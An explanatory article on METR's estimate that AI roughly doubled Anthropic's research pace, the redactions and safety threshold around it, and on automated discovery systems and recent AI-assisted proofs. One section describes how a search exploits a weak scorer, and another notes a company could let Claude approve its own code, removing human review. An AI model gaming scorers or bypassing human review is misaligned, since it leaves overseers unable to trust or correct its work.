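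METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their combined effort equalled about two and a half people working full time, and that they held around fifteen interviews. They saw internal figures on training, compute and headcount, the scores of unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free during the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

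In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, the sort that a computer or another model can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the project's staff hold this view, but METR reports considerable disagreement among them.

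The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the score of each Anthropic model against time and compared the slope before October 2025 with the slope after it. If the line had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, for example, progress on the index would be 1.9 times as fast. How far the answer depends on the method can be seen from METR's other calculations, which Bot Mutiny summarises:

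| What METR calculated | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the recent climb look too steep. If Anthropic's true rate of improvement before October 2025 was 25 percent higher than its scores showed, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would be a reason to trust the figure from Anthropic's models alone.

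The unreleased models are important to the result. In May 2026, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because Anthropic's Mythos model was a single data point and might owe its strength to an unusual jump in training compute. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for one jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. METR could add three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that these models are why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5. Three more points on the steeper line are good evidence against a single jump, but nobody outside Anthropic can run those models.

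### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI has added 0.8 of the old pace and everything else has added 0.2. At the bottom of METR's range, where the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, the same share would be 0.24 of the old pace, which a company might have trouble noticing.

METR reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, because Anthropic's compute growth did not speed up enough to produce the new slope. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that other candidates, such as a burst of hiring, a large new supply of data or a research breakthrough, might have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted.

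This is a reasonable argument, but a year is a short time, and two or three lucky breakthroughs in a row would produce much the same line. Progress has also accelerated before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up in 2024, apparently when companies introduced reasoning models, which human researchers had designed to work through a problem at length before answering.

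The timing also makes it harder to attribute the bend to AI. The line bends in October 2025, but by Anthropic's count Claude led almost none of its research until the following spring. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and thinks AI's share has grown since. If so, the line should keep getting steeper rather than bend only once. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, but with so few models it is hard to tell a curve from a line with a single bend.

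The interviews and surveys agree with the benchmarks, though METR gives some of them little weight. In informal Slack polls in October, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR called the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

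METR was right to discount the employees' estimates. If Redwood's rule of thumb is roughly correct, a true 12-fold gain should have produced much more than a doubling. But under Anthropic's rule of 40, even a 12-fold gain would be too small to explain most of the acceleration METR found. So either the employees are overestimating their gain by a factor of two or more, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. The first explanation is more likely because the developers in METR's earlier trial also overestimated their gain.

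METR also looked for obstacles and found no sign that a shortage of data, compute for training or experiments, or new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months. Its finding on compute concerns the same bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu had tried to estimate from much poorer data. But METR says that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and that it has little confidence in its conclusion.

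Mowshowitz reads the findings more boldly, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A doubled pace doesn't establish this. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on r, which measures whether AI's gains outpace the growing difficulty of research, and METR did not publish an estimate of it. Mowshowitz makes a stronger point when he notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, cautious experts underestimated the speed-up.

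### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and list the kinds of evidence involved. According to Bot Mutiny, the list includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

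Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions on the day the report appeared. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a company would also give them if the hidden evidence were weaker than METR thought, and outsiders can't tell whether it is. METR did see the evidence, though, and found it persuasive, which counts against this suspicion.

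Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. METR criticised redactions, even though it notes that doing so could make it lose access to companies in future.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own line

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Beyond that threshold, Anthropic must have stronger security and monitor its own development work more closely, so it matters whether the speed-up is 1.8 times or 2 times.

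In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have passed 2x. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied 1.97x. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling caused by AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month.

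METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

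METR's and Anthropic's estimates were closer than the headlines suggest. METR's doubling covers every cause of faster progress, while Anthropic's August statement was about AI alone. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, it speeds up progress by a factor of a little under 2, which is about what Anthropic had privately estimated. Anthropic's public report was wrong to state plainly that the number was below 2 when the estimate was near 2 and very uncertain. Anthropic could have published the private wording without giving competitors useful information.

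Anthropic's position then changed quickly. On 2 November, three days before METR published, it updated the papers for its stock-market listing. According to Syzov (2026), writing on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Anthropic added to the risk section that it had previously failed to detect significant accelerations until after they happened, and that it might soon reach the threshold because of what it expected from future models. In a further version on 10 November, it treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma*, which cites Gizmodo.

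Anthropic can treat the threshold as reached without conceding that AI had already doubled its pace, because the policy also covers an acceleration that the company only anticipates. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

### Research without a marking scheme

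METR's result covers only well-specified tasks, which is the strongest reason to doubt that AI research has sped up across the board. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that AI may not have improved as quickly at "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its own finding for 2024. Much research is messy in this sense, because much of the work is deciding what would count as a good result.

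In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two AI papers that were still unpublished, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis's team repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

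Two cases are very few, and authors who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please. Anthropic has also trained stronger models since. Still, the experiment measured whether researchers would accept the agents' work, which the companies' figures mostly don't. The authors accepted neither project, although the agents would have scored 100 percent on both if measured by the share of code they wrote.

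The technology writer Ramez Naam found a similar gap in OpenAI's figures in his September 2026 article *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He argued that the company's results on real research tasks were flat while it was announcing that AI had accelerated its research. This is awkward for OpenAI, but it doesn't refute METR, which studied a different company and claimed a doubling only for tasks that are easy to mark. Benchmark scores could rise twice as fast while performance on real research hardly moved. If that continued for another year or two, it would be good evidence that the speed-up is narrow.

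People at these companies still do several kinds of work that the loop depends on:

- They choose the goals. Favaro and Clark report that Claude can work out how to solve a loosely described problem, and can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but people still say what the problem is.
- They do the most important parts of model training, or at least direct them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions there by itself, although researchers at Anthropic told it of "signs of life".
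- They judge whether a result is correct and worth having, which is where the agents of Kirgis and colleagues failed.
- They decide when to start a training run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is very critical of Anthropic, reports that the company moved the start of its next one from November to January to improve security and alignment. It also quotes Amodei's view that AI cannot yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future".
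- They review the code.

Companies will probably be most tempted to hand code review over to AI early. It already slows Anthropic down, and a company could remove the delay in an afternoon by letting Claude approve the code Claude writes. Research would speed up immediately, but mistakes might go unnoticed for months.

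## How automated discovery systems work

Companies review code because a program can look right and still be wrong. A scientific idea can too, so an AI system that only produces ideas leaves much of the work to someone else. A discovery engine also tests its ideas, in a loop:

1. Propose candidates, such as formulas, programs or molecules.
2. Test each one.
3. Select those that did well.
4. Build the next proposals on them.

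The Darwin Gödel Machine applied this loop to its own code, but most discovery systems apply it to problems in mathematics, engineering or biology.

The loop doesn't suit every problem. Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture, gave three conditions for a suitable one:

- The number of possible solutions is enormous.
- There is a clear objective, so a computer can score how good a solution is.
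- There is either a lot of data or an accurate and efficient simulator, and preferably both.

A trained network is useful when a problem has too many possibilities to check, even though this also makes the problem harder. If there were only a few thousand, an ordinary program could try them all. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, so a program needs a trained network to pick out the moves worth considering. Go also meets the other two conditions, because the rules define who has won and a computer can simulate a game perfectly. Much of science doesn't meet all three conditions. For example, nobody has a formula that scores theories of how memory works.

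### AlphaFold: prediction from data

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape of a single protein by experiment can take years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the sequence of amino acids:

1. It looks up similar sequences from other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein.
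2. A neural network combines this evidence with physical constraints and predicts where the atoms are.
3. The prediction goes back into the network several times for refinement.

AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had determined over several decades. Its main test was CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. According to Hassabis, a prediction is useful to experimenters if its average error is below one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. AlphaFold 2 reached this accuracy in 2020, and the contest's organisers declared the problem solved. By the end of 2024, AlphaFold had predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over two million researchers had used it.

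AlphaFold covers only the first step of the loop. It attaches a confidence score to each prediction, but people still have to do the experiments. It usually predicts one fixed shape, although many proteins switch between several and some stretches of protein have no stable shape. It is also unreliable at predicting how a single mutation changes the structure. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extends the method to other biological molecules but does not remove these problems.

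Protein folding was an unusually good problem for AI because biologists had already built up a large, accurate archive. Few fields have anything similar.

### AlphaEvolve: programs and an automatic scorer

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, needs no archive because it gets its evidence by running programs. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, the user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a scorer, a piece of code that runs a program and gives it one or more numerical scores. The system then repeats these steps:

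1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with other programs that may provide useful ideas.
2. A language model reads these programs and their scores and proposes edits to the parent.
3. The scorer runs the edited program, often on easy tests first so that it wastes little time on bad ones.
4. The new program and its scores go into the database.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones. When Novikov and colleagues made the system start from the same program every time, its results were clearly worse, so building on earlier results does help. Variety among the models may help too. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that an expensive language model working alone sometimes did worse than one with occasional help from a cheap model. They suggest that the cheap model helped because its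 ideas, though usually worse, were different.

#### The search for a faster multiplication

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the answer. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his seven products are

ρ₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

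ρ₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

a₁₂ is the number in row 1, column 2 of the first matrix, and b₁₂ is the number in the same position in the second. The sum of the two products is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the top-right entry of the answer. Computing this entry still takes two multiplications, but Strassen reused both products in other entries, and reuse like this saves one multiplication overall.

A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so a programmer can apply Strassen's method to the blocks and again inside each block. This takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. AlphaEvolve looked for a method with fewer:

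- **What it proposed.** The language models did not write multiplication methods directly. They wrote programs that search for them. Mathematicians can represent matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional array of numbers, and anyone who can write this array as the sum of 48 pieces of a certain simple kind has a method with 48 multiplications. The starting program guessed the pieces at random and adjusted them little by little until their sum came close to the array.
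- **How it scored them.** The scorer ran each program from several random starting points and recorded the lowest number of multiplications it reached, and how often it reached that number. A program could therefore improve its score by matching a record more reliably, even if it didn't beat it. The scorer also rounded the numbers in each piece to the nearest whole or half number, to make sure that the method was exact.
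- **What it kept.** Promising programs became parents of later ones. Novikov and colleagues show one set of changes that took 15 rounds of edits. Among other things, the edits added random noise to help the search explore, and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values.

AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 sizes of matrix, though not for every size:

| Matrices | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
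|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

Going from 49 to 48 multiplications saves only 2 percent, but the saving grows if a programmer repeatedly divides a larger matrix into blocks. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has six levels of blocks, and the new method needs about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. However, it uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1 and take longer to multiply, so it had little practical use for ordinary matrices.

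Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon fixed this. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) converts AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs only ordinary fractions, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026) gives a version with smaller rounding errors. The three mathematicians also note that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in 2024, although his method cannot work without complex numbers. His result casts doubt on Google DeepMind's claim that AlphaEvolve made the first improvement in 56 years, but AlphaEvolve's method has turned out to be more useful.

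Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. Some improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one; the previous record was 592.

#### What it saved Google

Google's data centres waste some capacity because a machine can run out of memory while its processors are still partly free. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing which machine should take each job. Google introduced the formula in all its data centres, then measured an average recovery of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources.

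AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of code for training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23 percent on average. This speedup produced the 1 percent cut in training time that Whitfill and Wu mention, so the code must have accounted for only about a twentieth of that time. The work took days instead of the months engineers would have needed. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary parts from a chip circuit, though Google's other design software found the same improvement independently.

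Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since become a regular tool for designing Google's chips and has cut the extra writing to disk in Spanner, a Google database, by 20 percent. These are the company's own claims, but they are believable because each is a modest gain on something computers can measure, which is the kind of task AlphaEvolve suits best.

### Co-Scientist: debate and tournament

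Nobody can write a short program that scores a hypothesis about liver disease. Google's AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, uses language models as judges instead. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and several Gemini-based agents work on it:

1. One agent proposes hypotheses.
2. Another reviews them, for example by asking whether a hypothesis explains earlier observations better than existing theories do.
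3. A third compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes by staging a debate, and decides which is better.
4. The system develops the best hypotheses further and enters the new versions in the tournament.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), whose final version appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, explains that the ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. In the standard Elo system, the probability that A beats B is

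1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A hypothesis rated 1400 should therefore beat a newcomer about 76 percent of the time. But the rating measures only what the judging model prefers. If the model is biased towards fashionable explanations, more matches will make the ranking more precise without correcting the bias.

The evidence that matters comes from laboratories. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* lists three cases:

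- Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Some of them killed cancer cells in a dish at doses that a patient could receive.
- It suggested new drug targets for liver fibrosis, or scarring. Tests on small lumps of human liver tissue supported them.
- It proposed an explanation of how certain genes spread between bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College had already found the same explanation but had not yet published it.

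These results are encouraging, but cancer specialists reviewed the leukaemia proposals and chose which ones to test, according to Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026). The experiments therefore show that Co-Scientist and the specialists did well together, but do not show how good the system's ideas would have been without the specialists. The bacterial case is better evidence of what the system can do alone, but it is a single case.

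The non-profit FutureHouse published a similar system, Robin, on the same day. Robin covers more of the loop because it also analyses experimental results and suggests what to try next. Clinical Laboratory International reports that both teams called for closer links to automated laboratories, better fact-checking and more access to negative results. Scientists often don't publish failed experiments, so a system that learns from the literature can easily propose something several laboratories have already tried.

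### The AI Scientist: from idea to paper

The AI Scientist, a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI developed with several universities, carries out whole research projects. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it thinks of an idea in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data and writes a paper, which another part of the system then reviews. The first version needed people to supply a code template, but Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)* notes that the second does not.

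The researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) calls it the first paper written entirely by AI to pass formal peer review. The milestone is smaller than it sounds, because workshops are usually much easier to get into than the main conference. *AI Scientist Passes Workshop Review* reports that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard, and that the system had weaknesses in its ideas, code and writing. The system can also only do experiments that run on a computer.

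Peer review is a rather weak test for an automated discovery system. Reviewers mostly judge a paper by reading it and seldom repeat the experiments, so a well-written paper with a mistake in its code may do better than a clumsily written one that is correct. UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) quotes Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, who hopes for communities of AI agents in which each discovery "could build on the system's own prior discoveries". Mistakes that got through review would then spread into later work.

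### Why the cost of testing matters

A computer can often check a formal proof in minutes. Making and measuring a new material usually takes days, and testing a new drug takes years. If a problem needs 15 rounds of improvement, as one of AlphaEvolve's programs did, and each round depends on the last one's result, these times are multiplied by 15.

| Test | Time per round | Time for 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
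| Checking a proof | 5 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Making a material | 3 days | 45 days |
| Testing a drug in patients | 10 years | 150 years |

More laboratories could test more candidates at once, but they could not shorten the sequence of rounds. A much better AI might need fewer rounds, which is the best reason to expect progress in slow fields. AlphaEvolve avoids the problem because Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that require manual experiments.

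Researchers can replace a slow test with a quick one, such as testing a drug on cells before giving it to patients, but quick tests make more mistakes. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 drugs, of which 10 work. If a test on cells passes all 10 but also passes 5 percent of the others, about 510 drugs pass and only 2 percent of those work. Proposing 100,000 drugs would not improve this percentage. A second, independent test with the same error rate would raise it to about 29 percent. So once ideas are easy to generate, a better test can help more than a better source of ideas. Because quick tests make mistakes, the leukaemia drugs from Co-Scientist and the eye-disease drugs from Robin are still only candidates. Nature Asia notes that Robin's suggestions still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

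Simulation might remove some of this delay. Hassabis conjectured in his Nobel lecture that learning algorithms on ordinary computers can efficiently model any pattern found in nature. If he is right, models could eventually replace many experiments, as AlphaFold already replaces some. But a model needs either an accurate simulator or data to learn from, and AlphaFold's data took decades to collect.

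### How a search exploits a weak scorer

A search that keeps the highest-scoring programs will also find programs that score well only because of mistakes in the scorer. This requires no intention to cheat, because the search selects programs by their scores, regardless of how they got them.

Suppose, for example, that the scorer in the matrix search had accepted any method whose answers were correct to four decimal places. A method with 47 multiplications that was always slightly wrong would have beaten an exact one with 48, and the search would have based later programs on the wrong one. Rounding the numbers and requiring an exact answer prevents this.

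Google took other precautions in its data centres. Its engineers tested the scheduling formula on recent workloads that the search had not used. They also let it rank only machines that another program had already found suitable, so even a bad formula could not send a job to a machine unable to run it. When AlphaEvolve sped up another piece of code, software compared the old and new versions on random inputs, then experts confirmed that the new version was correct for every possible input.

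Writing a good scorer can take most of the effort. Georgiev and colleagues found that the language-model calls for one simple problem cost only a few dollars, and that setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve usually took no more than a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. People often don't realise they have left out a requirement until a program violates it.

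Co-Scientist's tournament and The AI Scientist's automated reviewer are much easier to exploit than a good mathematical scorer. Both reward text that a language model rates highly, and repeated selection may make the text more convincing without improving the idea.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and it comes close to being a perfect scorer. Here is a very short proof in Lean:

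`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` states that a + b = b + a for any two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The part after it is the proof, which here applies a theorem from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof follows from the rules of logic, the accepted axioms and earlier theorems. If any step is wrong, the kernel rejects the whole proof. A language model can therefore make thousands of wrong attempts and still end up with a valid proof, as long as one attempt is right.

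Georgiev and colleagues used three AI systems in sequence to study the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set of points can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean.

People must still check that the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Someone could then prove in Lean that two different numbers have a difference of 0, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. The kernel would accept the proof because it contains no mistake. People also need to check the definitions behind the statement, and that the proof has no unjustified axioms or gaps, both of which Lean can list.

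Checking that the formal statement matches the intended claim is far less work than checking the proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could run to hundreds of pages, while the statement, with its definitions, is short enough for many mathematicians to read carefully. The risk of a mismatch is greater when a language model translates the claim into Lean as well as proving it. If the model tries many translations and keeps the first it can prove, it may well keep a wrong one, because a wrong translation is often easier to prove.

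## What AI has discovered in mathematics and the laboratory sciences

Checking a proof takes little effort, so AI should make discoveries more easily in mathematics than in other sciences. Most of the well-known AI discoveries of 2026 were proofs.

The run began on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives almost 2n such pairs, and some other arrangements give more. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

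In July a seven-page AI paper drew attention to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that move points by polynomial formulas. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) preserves area, and another polynomial map, (x, y) → (x − y², y), undoes it. The conjecture is that another polynomial map can always undo a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant, which measures local stretching, is the same everywhere and not zero.

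The July paper led to a dispute about where its ideas came from. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted a mathematician whose unfinished draft had gone online in January 2025 without his knowledge. The mathematician believes the draft "became a feed of the AI models" 18 months later, though he doesn't claim to have proved this. Lean can't settle the dispute because it only checks whether proofs are correct. If he is right, he and his co-authors deserve part of the credit, even if the AI paper is entirely correct.

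### From August to October

The August result concerned the Riemann zeta function. Its zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, control how prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line. After decades of work, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of them do. Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this proven minimum to 67.2 percent.

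Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude generated 650 ideas, and none of them worked. When he asked it to try again, it directed about 60 subordinate agents for a day and a half, while Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The agents ran thousands of numerical checks, reviewed each other's proofs and downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found the result.

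Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the proof. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it at short notice, and another Anthropic employee worked with Claude to produce a Lean version. The paper, Claude (2026), lists the model as its author and says Sumner "guided the investigation", which seems to overstate his role if he mainly offered encouragement.

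Claude's proof combined several mathematicians' earlier results using an inequality. In a much simplified form, the inequality is that if a list of numbers has a positive sum S, and their squares add up to Q, then at least S²/Q of the numbers are positive. For example, if 100 numbers add up to 80 and their squares add up to 100, at least 64 of them are positive. In the proof, zeros on the line contribute something positive and zeros off the line something negative, so a minimum for the positive part is also a minimum for the number of zeros on the line.

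Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Even a bound of 100 percent would not prove it, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros don't change the percentage.

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow under these equations can break down after a finite time, which is one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September OpenAI said its agents had resolved a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day Alpöge, working in a personal capacity, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on how solutions to certain fluid equations break down under a smooth force.

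Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

Reports also disagree about whether OpenAI solved the prize problem. Understanding AI counts it as solved, while Hindustan Times still listed the Poincaré conjecture as the only solved Millennium problem in November. The official description of the Navier-Stokes problem accepts a proof of breakdown under a smooth outside force, so a result of this kind can qualify. But the institute will not decide soon. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least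 two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it.

A formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2, also appeared in September. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, but the formal version showed that a computer could check one of the longest and most difficult proofs in modern number theory.

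In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that about 45 percent came with Lean code. Of the remaining 400 or so, three were withdrawn because of a sign error. That is a low error rate if those three are the only faulty ones, but nobody can know that until mathematicians have read the rest. The post also warns that AI-generated Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release.

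### What the Riemann hypothesis claims

Prime numbers seem to appear at random, but there is a good formula for roughly how many to expect. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the figures for the first million numbers. They contain 78,498 primes, and a method due to Carl Friedrich Gauss predicts about 78,627, so it is off by 129. The Riemann hypothesis amounts to a claim about how large such errors can get. If it is true, the error for the numbers up to x is always less than

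√x × ln(x) / 8π

once x is above about 2,700. For a million, this limit is about 550.

The link to primes goes through the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which they can picture as points on a plane. Its zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find and don't matter here. Each of the other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to x. The wave's height grows roughly like x^a, where a is the zero's horizontal position. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that a is always 1/2.

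A zero at a = 0.6 would produce a wave about 10¹² high at x = 10²⁰, instead of 10¹⁰, so the primes would deviate from the prediction by a hundred times as much. Programs had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but a proof must cover all of the infinitely many zeros.

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website, with a proof in about 17 million lines of Lean. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, similar functions that describe how primes divide into groups, such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

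Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasts on the site Metaculus pointed to the 2040s in July and still to 2035 just before the announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. When someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within 40 days, it gave a probability of 0.05 percent.

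### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

The proof derives from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov showed that a set of points was small by constructing a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated ten times at every point in the set, the set has at most 100 points.

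A polynomial is zero many times over at a point if its derivatives are zero there too. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge needed a substitute. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes an outline in which Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explains the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. Among ordinary whole numbers, any nonzero multiple of 2¹⁰ is at least 1,024 in size, so a multiple smaller than that must be zero.

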